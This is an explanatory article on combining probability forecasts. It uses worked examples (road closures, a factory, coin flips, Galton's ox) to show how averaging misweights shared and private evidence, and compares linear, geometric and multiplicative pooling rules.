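# Shared and independent evidence in pooled probabilities: what averaging misweights and how to combine forecasts

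## Credences, evidence and the pooling problem

Opinion pooling means combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. A panel of climate scientists must do this when a government wants one figure, as must anyone who publishes a combined estimate of the risk from AI. Most people pool by taking some kind of mean or median. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, found it hard to name a real case where anyone did otherwise. Central banks and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters combine forecasts this way, the former for inflation, and business sites average analysts' predictions of company earnings.

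The average of the same forecasts is identical whether the forecasters all read one document or each learned something the others don't know. But the probability that their combined evidence supports can differ a great deal between those two situations.

### Credences and odds

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow should have a credence of 0.2 that it will not. Real people's credences do not always add up to 1 in this way, but most work on pooling assumes that they do. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) call this assumption an idealization in *Opinion Pooling*.

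The odds of a claim with probability p are p/(1−p), the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of q correspond to a probability of q/(1+q). Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The table uses natural logarithms; another base would change only the unit.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
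| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

How much a given rise in probability changes the odds depends on where it starts. Going from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while going from 90% to 99%, also nine points, multiplies them by 11. It therefore takes far more evidence to move a person from 90% to 99% than from 50% to 59%.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

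Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence should make. In odds form it reads:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. This follows from Bayes' theorem, which gives the new probability of a claim H given evidence E as P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this by the corresponding expression for "not H" cancels P(E), so the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

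Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, work through a screening test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test comes back positive for 99% of those with the disease and for 2% of those without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.02, or about 50. Before the test, the odds of disease are 0.005/0.995, roughly 1 to 200. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The patient is still probably healthy despite the strong evidence, because the starting odds were so low.

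With several pieces of evidence the rule applies again and again, each time to the odds that the last step produced. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a Second World War paper that reached the public in typeset form only in 2015, has a good example. One man in five dies of heart failure, so for a man picked at random the odds are 1 to 4. Three facts about him then come in. (The figures are Turing's own inventions, "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".)

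| Fact | Share among heart-failure deaths | Share among other deaths | Likelihood ratio | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 4.3 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10 | 10 |
| All three together | | | 64 | 18.1 |

The three ratios multiply to 64, and 64 times the starting odds of 1/4 gives 16 to 1, or 94%. The last column shows the same calculation as addition, in decibans. A ratio's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. The unit suited codebreakers who might have thousands of factors to combine. The starting odds are worth about −6 decibans and the evidence adds 18.1, for a total of 12.1, which is again 16 to 1. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale.

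"Independent" here means that the facts are independent of one another among the men who died of heart failure, and also among the men who did not. They need not be independent overall, and usually they are not. Orloff and Bloom show the difference with five dice that have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. For any given die, the first roll doesn't affect the second. But a 7 on the first roll rules out the two smallest dice, which makes an 11 on the second more likely. Similarly, two forecasters with separate sources will tend to lean the same way because both sources respond to the same fact, so their agreement does not prove that they copied from each other or read the same newspaper.

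The starting odds are often the least certain number in the calculation. Turing considered three intercepted messages that all had the letters V and G in the 17th and 18th places, and asked whether a rule of the cipher required this. He put the chance of such a rule before seeing the messages at 1 in 5,000,000, the product of a "complete guess", a slightly better guess and one solid figure. The evidence then multiplied the odds by 676 cubed (there are 676 possible pairs of letters), which brought them to about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. He added that the calculation allowed for only two theories, and that there might be others nobody had suggested. People who start from different odds can still agree on a likelihood ratio, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out, since it depends on how well the claim predicts the evidence and not on how plausible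 the claim was beforehand. This helps with pooling, because one person can adopt another's likelihood ratio without also adopting their starting odds.

### Shared evidence, private evidence and the baseline

Ana and Ben want to know whether a mountain road will be open on Saturday. Both have read the road authority's weekly report, and both think it supports a probability of 20% on its own. Ben then phones the depot and hears that the ploughs are already out. He judges that he would be six times as likely to hear this if the road will be open on Saturday as if it will not. His odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, which is a probability of 60%. Ana, who made no call, stays at 20%.

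The report is shared evidence because every forecaster in the group has used it, while the phone call is private evidence because only one has. The 20% is the baseline, the probability based on the shared evidence alone.

Ben knows everything that Ana knows and one thing more, so their combined evidence supports 60%. Someone who receives only the two figures, 20% and 60%, and averages them gets 40%. Multiplying the odds gives a worse answer, 1/4 × 6/4 = 3/8, or a probability of 27%, because it counts the discouraging report twice and the phone call only once.

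The same forecast can reflect private evidence for or against an event, depending on the baseline. A forecast of 30% implies that the forecaster has seen evidence against the event if the baseline is 50%, but evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio of about 8, if the baseline is 5%. Forecasters seldom report the baseline, so whoever pools the forecasts often has to estimate it.

In almost every real group, only some members share some of the evidence, such as two forecasters out of five, and people interpret the same evidence differently. If a third person reads the same road report and arrives at 30%, the group has a new interpretation but no new evidence. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) build their analysis on two pure cases, one where everybody has the same information but may interpret it differently, and one where everybody has separate information on top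 of a common background. They acknowledge that many groups fall in between.

### Several probabilities in, one out

The pooling problem is how to combine several probabilities for the same event into one. A pooling rule is any fixed procedure for doing this, and averaging is the most familiar of many.

No rule that uses only the forecasters' probabilities can be right in every case, because the right answer also depends on whether the forecasters share evidence. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) illustrates this with a coin that may have two heads. Suppose half the coins in a bag have two heads and the rest are fair. Someone draws one, and two forecasters each see a toss come up heads. Heads is twice as probable with a two-headed coin as with a fair one, so each forecaster moves from even odds to 2 to 1 and reports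 a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If both watched the same toss, their combined evidence supports 2/3. If they watched separate tosses, it supports odds of 4 to 1, or 80%.

How best to combine forecasts also depends on what the pooled figure is for. People want one for at least three reasons, and they often switch between them without noticing.

A group sometimes needs a probability that is a fair compromise among its members. A trade union's executive committee, for example, may have to act on a single probability even though its members disagree and may keep their own beliefs. The figure then has to represent the members properly, which may mean weighting everyone equally even if some are better judges than others. If Ana and Ben settle on 40% because each has moved the same distance, the compromise is fair to both. Dietrich and List call fairness of this kind a procedural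 ground for averaging. They think averaging can be defended on procedural grounds but not as a way of following the evidence.

Sometimes a reader wants a summary of opinion. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a policymaker who wants to know what three epidemiologists think about whether polio will be eradicated by 2030. The epidemiologists' credences are 20%, 60% and 70%. The mean (50%) and the median (60%) both accurately summarize these opinions, but neither is yet an estimate of how likely eradication is. The policymaker would learn more from seeing all three credences.

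Sometimes the question is what probability all the forecasters' evidence supports when each piece is counted once. In the road example this is 60%. Turing's example of the dead man shows that this probability can differ greatly from a summary of the forecasts. Suppose three people all know that one man in five dies of heart failure, and each knows a different one of the three facts. The person who knows that the man died in bed gives 40%, the one who knows about the father gives 37.5%, and the one who knows about the bedroom gives 71%. Their mean is just under 50%, but the three facts together support 94%, which is higher than any of the individual forecasts.

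The most common mistake is to treat a summary of experts' probabilities as the probability that the evidence supports. When a newspaper reports that "experts put the chance at 50%", most readers will take a summary of some experts' opinions as a fact about how likely the event is.

From here on, we judge a pooling rule by how close it comes to the probability that all the evidence supports. We consider fairness and faithful summary only where they would change the choice of rule. In practice, a rule can use only the information that the reported predictions reveal, and Satopää defines an efficient rule as one that uses all of it. A forecaster who has found equally strong reasons for and against an event will report the same probability as one who has learned nothing, and no rule can recover the difference from that number alone.

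### Calibration and the Brier score

To test whether a rule comes close, researchers apply it to past questions whose answers they now know, and they need a way to score the results.

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Satopää cites earlier studies that found good calibration among meteorologists, bookmakers, economic forecasters and experienced tournament bridge players, but good calibration is far from universal. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and it rained only half the time when the forecast was 80% or higher.

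A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities on days when the event happens than on days when it does not. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If someone gives 90% and 70% to two events that happen, and 60% and 20% to two that do not, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04. The score is their average, 0.50/4 = 0.125.

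Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so for yes/no questions it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern score. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. Scores from different publications are directly comparable only if they use the same version.

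Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed, and the squared gap has this property. If the evidence supports probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero only when p equals q. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The same formula applies to pooling errors. Averaging Ana's and Ben's probabilities gives 40% where the evidence supports 60%, which adds an expected penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, to the unavoidable 0.24.

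For rare events the penalty is too small to be much use. If the evidence supports 1% and a pooled forecast says 0.1%, the odds are wrong by a factor of about ten, but the expected Brier score gets worse by less than 0.0001. It would take a very large number of resolved questions to tell the two forecasts apart by their scores.

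## What averaging does to shared and private evidence

In the road example, only Ben had private evidence, and averaging his forecast with Ana's left the pooled figure 20 points too low. The error is larger when each forecaster has different private evidence. They can then all report the same probability even when their combined evidence supports a much higher one.

### Three forecasters who all say 40%

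Three people want to know whether a factory will close within a year. They agree that about one in ten factories of this kind does, so their prior odds are 1:9. All three read the same newspaper article reporting that the factory has lost a large customer. Such a report is twice as likely for a factory that will close as for one that won't, so the article has a likelihood ratio of 2.

Each of them then learns one thing the others don't know. One hears from a supplier that orders have stopped, another hears that two senior managers have resigned, and the third finds out that the owner has had the site valued. Each item has a likelihood ratio of 3. We assume all the items are independent in the sense explained earlier.

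| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1:9 | 10% |
| Prior and article | 2:9 | 18% |
| Prior, article and one private item | 6:9, or 2:3 | 40% |
| Prior, article and two private items | 2:1 | 67% |
| Prior, article and all three private items | 6:1 | 86% |

Each forecaster has reached the third row and reports 40%. The arithmetic mean, the median and the geometric mean of the odds therefore all give 40%, but all the evidence together supports 86%.

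Multiplying the three reported odds makes the answer worse. Three factors of 2:3 give 8:27, or 23%, which is lower than any forecast even though every private item points towards closure. Each report of 40% already contains the prior of 1:9, so the product counts the prior three times. It also counts the article three times, which only partly offsets the repeated prior.

Someone who knows the prior could multiply the updates instead. Each forecaster moved from odds of 1:9 to 6:9, a factor of 6. Applying that factor three times to the prior odds gives 216:9, which is 24:1 or 96%. This method counts the prior only once, but it still counts the article three times.

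The correct calculation multiplies the baseline odds by each forecaster's update from that baseline. The prior and the article are both shared, so the baseline is 2:9, or 18%. Each of the three forecasters then updated by a factor of 3, which multiplies the baseline odds by 27 and gives 6:1. But nobody can work out the baseline from the reports alone. If the article had had a likelihood ratio of 6 and nobody had found anything else, all three forecasters would still have said 40%, and 40% would have been correct.

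### The weight of each item

Log-odds show how much each piece of evidence contributes. Let b be the log-odds of the baseline, and let v₁ to vₙ be the logarithms of the private likelihood ratios. Forecaster i reports b + vᵢ, so

average of the reports = b + (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n

all the evidence = b + v₁ + … + vₙ

The average contains the baseline once, as it should, but only 1/n of each private item. In the factory example, the baseline b is −1.50 and each private item is worth 1.10. The average is −0.41, a probability of 40%, while the sum of the baseline and all the private items is 1.79, a probability of 86%.

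| Method | Weight on prior | Weight on article | Weight on each private item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence counted once | 1 | 1 | 1 | 86% |
| Average of the log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 40% |
| Product of the reported odds | 3 | 3 | 1 | 23% |
| Product of the updates from the prior | 1 | 3 | 1 | 96% |

The second and third rows have the same proportions because multiplying the reported odds triples every weight in the average. Stretching the average away from 50% also scales every weight equally, so it cannot restore the right balance between shared and private evidence. Someone who knows the baseline can restore that balance by stretching the average away from the baseline instead.

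These weights are exact for geometric pooling. Linear pooling has no such simple decomposition when the forecasts differ, but it has the same limitation because an arithmetic mean can't fall outside the range of the forecasts.

The gap widens as more people contribute. If each forecaster holds a private item with a likelihood ratio of 3, the average stays at 40%, but the combined evidence supports odds of 54:1 (98%) with five forecasters and about 13,000:1 with ten.

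Averaging still goes wrong when the private evidence conflicts. If the third forecaster had instead found something reassuring, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, the reports would be 40%, 40% and 7%. The reassuring item cancels one of the alarming ones, which leaves a single item with a ratio of 3, so the correct answer is 40%. The arithmetic mean is 29%. Averaging the log-odds gives the right answer only if the private items cancel completely, so that together they don't change the probability.

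### Estimating the bias of a coin

Much of the research on shared evidence uses a different model, in which people estimate a quantity from samples. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, and Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, both ran experiments of this kind. Peker's subjects predicted how many heads a coin of unknown bias would produce in 100 flips. They all saw the same 10 sample flips, and some also saw 10 flips of their own.

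Five judges all have private flips and no prior opinion about the coin. The shared flips contain 7 heads, and the five private samples contain 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Each judge combines the shared sample and their own to estimate the share of heads, which gives 50%, 55%, 55%, 55% and 60%. The average is 55%, but the judges have seen 60 different flips between them, with 27 heads, so the evidence supports 45%.

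Each judge's estimate gives half its weight to the shared flips and half to that judge's private flips, so the average also gives the shared flips half the weight. They should get one sixth, because they are only 10 of the 60 flips. Each private sample gets a tenth of the weight when it should also get a sixth. One shared flip therefore affects the average as much as five private flips do.

In general, when n judges share m flips and each also sees ℓ private flips, the simple average gives the shared flips a weight of m/(m + ℓ), but the correct weight is m/(m + nℓ). Palley (2016) points out in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* that the simple average would be exactly right in this model if there were no shared flips and the private samples were equal in size.

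A common prior acts like extra shared flips. If all five judges start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, it is as if they had all seen one more head and one more tail. The shared part then has a weight of 12/22, or 55%, in the average, while its correct weight is 12/62, or 19%. People also bring priors that the experimenter did not give them. Palley and Soll found that their participants' forecasts leaned towards 50 heads in 100, and suggest that this may be because some participants believed coins are usually fair.

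### Is this double-counting?

The two models seem to give conflicting results for averaging. Averaging gave the shared evidence exactly the right weight in the factory example, but three times the right weight in the coin example.

They disagree only because they measure weight differently. The weights in an estimate of a proportion sum to 1, so too little weight on the private flips means too much on the shared ones. But the same coin figures can also be described as movements from a baseline, which here is the 70% estimate from the shared flips alone. The private flips are 40% heads. Pooling all 60 flips would move the estimate down 25 points, to 45%, but averaging moves it only 15. Described this way, the shared flips have their full weight and the private flips have too little, just as in the factory example.

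In both models the shared evidence gets n times too much weight relative to each private item. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) show in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast of Earnings* that the mean of analysts' earnings forecasts puts too much weight on the analysts' common information relative to their private information. To correct this, they add a positive multiple of the mean's latest change to the current mean, which moves the forecast further in the direction of that change.

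"Double-counting" is a misleading name for this. In the factory example, we counted a piece of evidence more than once only when we multiplied. Satopää also objects to the double-counting explanation because the best available correction often gives shared evidence even more weight than averaging does.

His example has two experts and three interns. Each intern independently predicts some quantity. One intern reports only to the first expert, one only to the second, and one to both. Suppose the quantity is a shop's sales next month, in units above the usual level, and the interns' findings are equally informative. If each finding justifies an increase of 6 units, each expert forecasts an increase of 12, and all three findings together justify 18.

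| Rule | Weight on each private finding | Weight on the shared finding | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three findings counted once | 1 | 1 | +18 |
| Average of the experts | 1/2 | 1 | +12 |
| Sum of the experts | 1 | 2 | +24 |
| Best fixed weights (2/3 on each expert) | 2/3 | 4/3 | +16 |

The person who combines the forecasts sees only the experts' totals. Any weight on an expert applies to both the private and the shared finding in that expert's number, so no choice of weights can produce the first row. Giving the private findings more influence requires overweighting the shared one. If each expert gets a weight of 2/3, the weight on each of the three findings is off by a third. This produces a smaller expected squared error than weighting the shared finding correctly and halving the other two.

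Satopää adds that the evidence known to every member of a group probably shrinks as the group grows. If so, averaging underweights a growing share of what the group knows.

### Why averages are under-confident

Researchers proved versions of this result several times before Satopää. He credits one of the earliest to the economist Clive Granger, who showed in 1989 that an equal-weighted mean is inefficient when each forecaster's information is half shared and half private. In Satopää's account, *Coherent combination of experts' opinions* (Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera, 1995) showed that a weighted average of two calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event always wastes information unless one forecaster knows everything the other does. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) then proved that a weighted average of any number of differing calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated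 and not sharp enough, meaning it stays too far from 0 and 1. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended this from probabilities to forecasts of quantities such as GDP.

We can check the result with the bag from the previous section, in which half the coins have two heads. Two forecasters each see a separate toss of the same coin. A forecaster who sees heads gives a 67% probability that the coin has two heads, as before, and one who sees tails knows that the coin is fair.

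| Tosses | How often | Forecasts | Average | Both tosses support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 67%, 67% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 67%, 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0%, 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but their average is not. When the average is 67%, the coin has two heads 80% of the time, and when it is 33%, the coin never has two heads. Both averages are too close to 50%, the probability that the coin has two heads before anyone tosses it.

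Averaging still beats picking one of the forecasters, which is why it has a good reputation, but it achieves less than half of the available improvement. The expected Brier score is 0.167 for each forecaster alone, 0.139 for the average, and 0.100 for the probabilities in the last column.

Satopää's explanation is that calibrated forecasts spread further from the base rate as forecasters learn more. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives it every time, while one who knows everything says 0% or 100%. A forecast that uses all the group's information should therefore vary at least as much from question to question as the forecasts of the best-informed member. Averaging instead reduces variation. Satopää proves that an average with fixed weights is under-confident compared with both a recalibrated version of itself and the best use of the individual forecasts. This result applies to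 many questions taken together, and an average can still be too extreme on a single question.

Switching to another kind of mean does not help much. Satopää defines a strict mean as any rule whose result lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts whenever two forecasters disagree. Geometric and trimmed means are strict means, as is the median in nearly all realistic cases. He proves that no strict mean can use all the information in calibrated forecasts if the forecasters sometimes disagree and each has a finite amount of information.

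To see why, suppose the combined evidence supports a probability of 80%, the highest it supports in any situation. Each forecaster's own probability is an average of what the combined evidence would support over all the situations that this forecaster cannot tell apart, so none of them can be above 80%. Unless every forecaster is at exactly 80%, a strict mean of their probabilities is below 80%. If they are all at 80%, the same argument applies to the next-highest value, and so on down to a case where they disagree.

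The theorem needs both conditions. Satopää constructs a case with infinitely detailed information in which a strict mean is efficient, but he does not think it has any practical relevance, since by one estimate the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits. A rule that can also return the lowest or highest forecast can be efficient in ordinary cases too. Suppose two people forecast whether a die has landed on an even number. One knows only whether it is a 1, and the other knows only whether it is a 6. If the first says 0% or the second says 100%, that person knows the answer, and the pooled figure should match their forecast. Otherwise they say 60% and 40%, and the pooled figure should be 50%.

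The theorem doesn't measure how much a mean loses. The loss can be small when the forecasters know nearly the same things and large when they don't. In Satopää's best-known example, one doctor sees only a patient's MRI scan and another sees only a blood test. Neither finds any sign of illness, and each gives a 90% probability that the patient is healthy. Someone who saw both results would be more confident than either doctor, but every mean of 90% and 90% is 90%. If 80% of such patients are healthy before testing, each clean result multiplies the odds of being healthy by 2.25, and two independent clean results raise the probability to about 95%.

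All of this assumes that the forecasters are calibrated. Many people are overconfident, and because averaging pushes the pooled figure toward under-confidence, it can then bring that figure closer to the truth. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, cites theoretical and empirical work by Stephen Hora that supports this.

People also misjudge their own evidence in ways that differ from person to person, and averaging is good at removing these errors. Satopää shows that, as a crowd grows, the average of error-prone forecasts converges to an average of the calibrated ones, so it is still inefficient. But a rule that treats every difference between forecasters as information will include their mistakes in the pooled forecast. Whoever combines the forecasts therefore needs some idea of whether forecasters differ because they know different things or because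 some have made mistakes.

### Shared errors in large crowds

Averaging many judgments cancels only the errors that judges make separately. Suppose the coin in the earlier example lands heads 40% of the time. Some judges' private samples will contain too many heads and others too few, and with enough judges these errors average out. But every judge sees the same 7 heads in the shared sample, so adding more judges brings their average to 55%, while an estimate from all the separate flips would approach 40%.

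Peker gives a formula for this error. If the shared evidence points to s and the truth is θ, the expected error of the average is

(1 − pω)(s − θ)

where p is the share of judges who have private evidence and ω is the weight that they give it in their own estimates. The number of judges does not appear. With p = 1 and ω = 1/2, half of the 30-point error in the shared flips survives. If only one judge in five has private flips, 90% of it survives and the average is 67%. Excluding the judges who have no private flips therefore helps, but it cannot remove the error, because the remaining judges have used the shared flips too. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) likewise starts from the point that this bias does not shrink as the crowd grows.

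The loss can also be measured in flips. In the coin model, five judges see 60 flips between them, but their average is only about as accurate as an estimate from 33 independent flips. Even with infinitely many judges, the average is only as accurate as an estimate from 40.

The factory forecasters face the same difficulty. If the newspaper article was wrong and should have carried no weight, each of them should have said 25% instead of 40%. The average is then 15 points too high, however many forecasters there are. Combining the private evidence in full can outweigh the shared error, though it doesn't remove it. With ten forecasters and all the evidence properly combined, the mistaken article would change the odds from about 6,600:1 to about 13,000:1, which barely changes the probability.

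### Galton's ox

A famous success of averaging comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analyzed 787 usable guesses, some from butchers and farmers and others from people with little relevant knowledge. The median guess was 1207 lb, and the true weight was 1198 lb.

Both numbers were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the original worksheets and found that the median was 1208 lb and the ox had weighed 1197 lb. Galton had copied the weight incorrectly and then, it seems, changed the wrong figure when he tried to make the arithmetic consistent. The mean guess, which he published in a later letter, was 1197 lb, exactly the ox's weight. The old figures still appear, for example in Dietrich and List (2026), *Collective intelligence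 through aggregation*.

Satopää attributes the crowd's success to the fact that everyone was looking at the same ox. The visitors had nearly the same information, so averaging had little private evidence to underweight. Their guesses differed mostly because they judged its weight with varying skill, and guesses that were too high cancelled guesses that were too low. Satopää and Ungar describe this as reducing measurement error, which they distinguish from collecting information.

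The crowd was also lucky. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so even with no common bias, the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss by about 2 lb. More importantly, nothing about the ox seems to have misled all the visitors in the same direction. If its build had made everyone guess 5% too high, the mean would have been 60 lb too high, and another thousand entries would not have reduced that error. One competition cannot show how often crowds avoid such errors, and *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) warns that much of the evidence for the wisdom of crowds is anecdotes like this one.

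Forecasting world events differs from guessing the weight of an ox because it takes specific knowledge that different people hold. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, collected thousands of probability forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Satopää reports that the project's averages were under-confident, as his analysis would predict.

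## Choosing a pooling rule according to who knows what

The visitors who guessed the ox's weight had nearly the same information, while the factory forecasters each knew something the others did not. No single rule suits both groups. Each of the three best-known rules follows from requirements that are reasonable only for some groups.

### Three formulas

Suppose n forecasters each give probabilities for a question's possible outcomes, exactly one of which is true. Let pᵢ(x) be the probability that forecaster i gives to outcome x.

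Linear pooling takes a weighted arithmetic mean:

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + … + wₙpₙ(x)

The weights w₁ to wₙ cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Geometric pooling uses the same kind of weights as powers:

p(x) = c × p₁(x)^w₁ × … × pₙ(x)^wₙ

The constant c rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For a yes/no question with equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the individual odds.

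Multiplicative pooling multiplies the probabilities without averaging them:

p(x) = c × p₀(x) × p₁(x) × … × pₙ(x)

The extra factor p₀ corrects for what the forecasters share. If they share a baseline b(x), the right correction is 1/b(x)ⁿ⁻¹, as explained below. For a yes/no question, this means multiplying the reported odds together and dividing by the baseline odds n − 1 times.

| Rule, with equal weights | Road: 20% and 60%, baseline 20% | Factory: 40%, 40% and 40%, baseline 18% |
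|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40% | 40% |
| Geometric | 38% | 40% |
| Multiplicative, no correction | 27% | 23% |
| Multiplicative, baseline divided out | 60% | 86% |

Only the last row matches what the evidence supports in these two examples. On the log-odds scale, geometric pooling averages the reports, and uncorrected multiplicative pooling (the plain product, also known as Upco) adds them. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) therefore puts both in one family, where the pooled log-odds of two forecasters are α times the sum of their log-odds. Geometric pooling has α = 1/2 and Upco has α = 1. Upco needs no correction if the baseline is 50%.

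### One event at a time

When there are at least three possible outcomes, only linear pooling rules satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List credit the proof to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event may depend only on the probabilities people give to that event. Unanimity preservation means that if everyone has the same probabilities for everything, the group must have them too. With just two outcomes, the geometric mean of the odds also meets both requirements, so this theorem gives no reason to prefer the arithmetic mean for a single yes/no question.

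Eventwise independence lets a panel pool its opinions on one event at a time, so adding hail to the agenda can't change the pooled probability of snow. But it also forces the panel to keep each member's weight the same for every event. If an economist counted for more on inflation and a doctor for more on epidemics, the pooled probabilities might not add up as probabilities must.

Linear pooling with fixed weights also ignores relevant information. Dietrich and List ask why the pooled probability of "snow or wind" should depend only on the probabilities people give for that combination, when they have also given probabilities for snow and for wind. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) gives another example. A man wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and asks two professors for probabilities that also cover whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one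 professor took that possibility seriously, the man would also trust that professor less about where Nixon lives. But a linear pool with fixed weights gives New Jersey the same probability as if nobody had mentioned extraterrestrials.

### Evidence that reaches everyone

Suppose the whole group receives new information and agrees on its likelihood ratio. External Bayesianity requires the result to be the same whether the members update their own probabilities and then pool them, or pool first and then update the pooled probability.

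Linear pooling fails this test. If two forecasters at 20% and 80% receive the same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, their odds rise from 1:4 and 4:1 to 1:1 and 16:1.

| Rule | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50%, then 80% | 50% and 94%, then 72% |
| Geometric | 50%, then 80% | 50% and 94%, then 80% |

The proof that geometric pooling always passes is short. Updating multiplies each forecaster's probability for an outcome by a likelihood L, apart from rescaling. The geometric pool of the updated probabilities is therefore proportional to

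(p₁L)^w₁ × … × (pₙL)^wₙ = p₁^w₁ × … × pₙ^wₙ × L^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

The weights sum to 1, so the last factor is L, the same factor that updating the pooled figure would contribute. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes that this condition is necessary. If two forecasters each had a weight of 1, the group would count the common evidence twice.

A group that breaks this requirement lets whoever controls the timing of the evidence influence the final probability. In the example, someone who wanted a high figure would hold the evidence back until the group had pooled, and get 80% instead of 72%.

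One defence of linear pooling is that new evidence should change its weights too. Suppose the evidence had an 80% chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The forecaster at 20% would have expected it with probability 0.32, and the one at 80% with probability 0.68. If we reweight the forecasters in proportion to these probabilities, the average of their updated forecasts, 50% and 94%, is 80%, the same as if we had pooled first and then updated. This makes sense if we think one of them has the right model and we are learning which. It also explains a result in *Consensus in Motion* (2025), that the order of pooling and updating doesn't matter for linear pooling when the group learns something to which all its members had given the same probability. The weights then stay the same because nobody predicted the evidence better than anyone else.

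Dietrich and List point out that rules other than geometric pooling also satisfy external Bayesianity and unanimity preservation, including some whose weights depend on the opinions being pooled. Further technical conditions exclude these other rules, but Dietrich and List do not find those conditions compelling in their own right.

Another reason to average log-odds when everyone has the same evidence is that people's errors may be symmetric on the log-odds scale. Suppose the evidence supports 95%, which is log-odds of 2.94. Half the forecasters overstate the log-odds by 2 and report 99.3%, and half understate them by 2 and report 72%. Averaging their log-odds gives 95%, but averaging their probabilities gives 86%. If their errors were symmetric on the probability scale, the arithmetic mean would be accurate. In the middle of the scale the choice makes little difference, as with the 40%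 and 38% in the road example.

### Evidence that reaches one person

In the factory example, each new item reached only one person. The matching requirement for this case is individualwise Bayesianity, under which the pooled probabilities should be the same whether one member learns something privately before the group pools or the group learns it afterwards.

Suppose all three factory forecasters have read the article and are at the baseline of 18%. One of them then hears about the cancelled orders, which have a likelihood ratio of 3, and moves to 40%. If the group had pooled first, at 18%, and then heard the news together, it would also have moved to 40%. Geometric pooling of 18%, 18% and 40% gives only 24%, because it counts the news at a third of its full weight. Multiplicative pooling with the baseline divided out gives 40%.

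Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative rules are the only ones that satisfy individualwise Bayesianity. Multiplicative rules satisfy it because multiplying one forecaster's probabilities by L multiplies the whole product by L. To see that no other rule does, take any rule that satisfies it and suppose every forecaster starts by giving all outcomes equal probability. Call the pooled result p₀. We can treat the first forecaster's actual opinion p₁ as the result of updating those equal probabilities on private evidence with likelihood p₁. By individualwise Bayesianity, the group's result must then become proportional to p₀p₁. Adding the other forecasters' opinions in the same way gives p₀p₁p₂ and finally p₀p₁…pₙ, which is the multiplicative formula.

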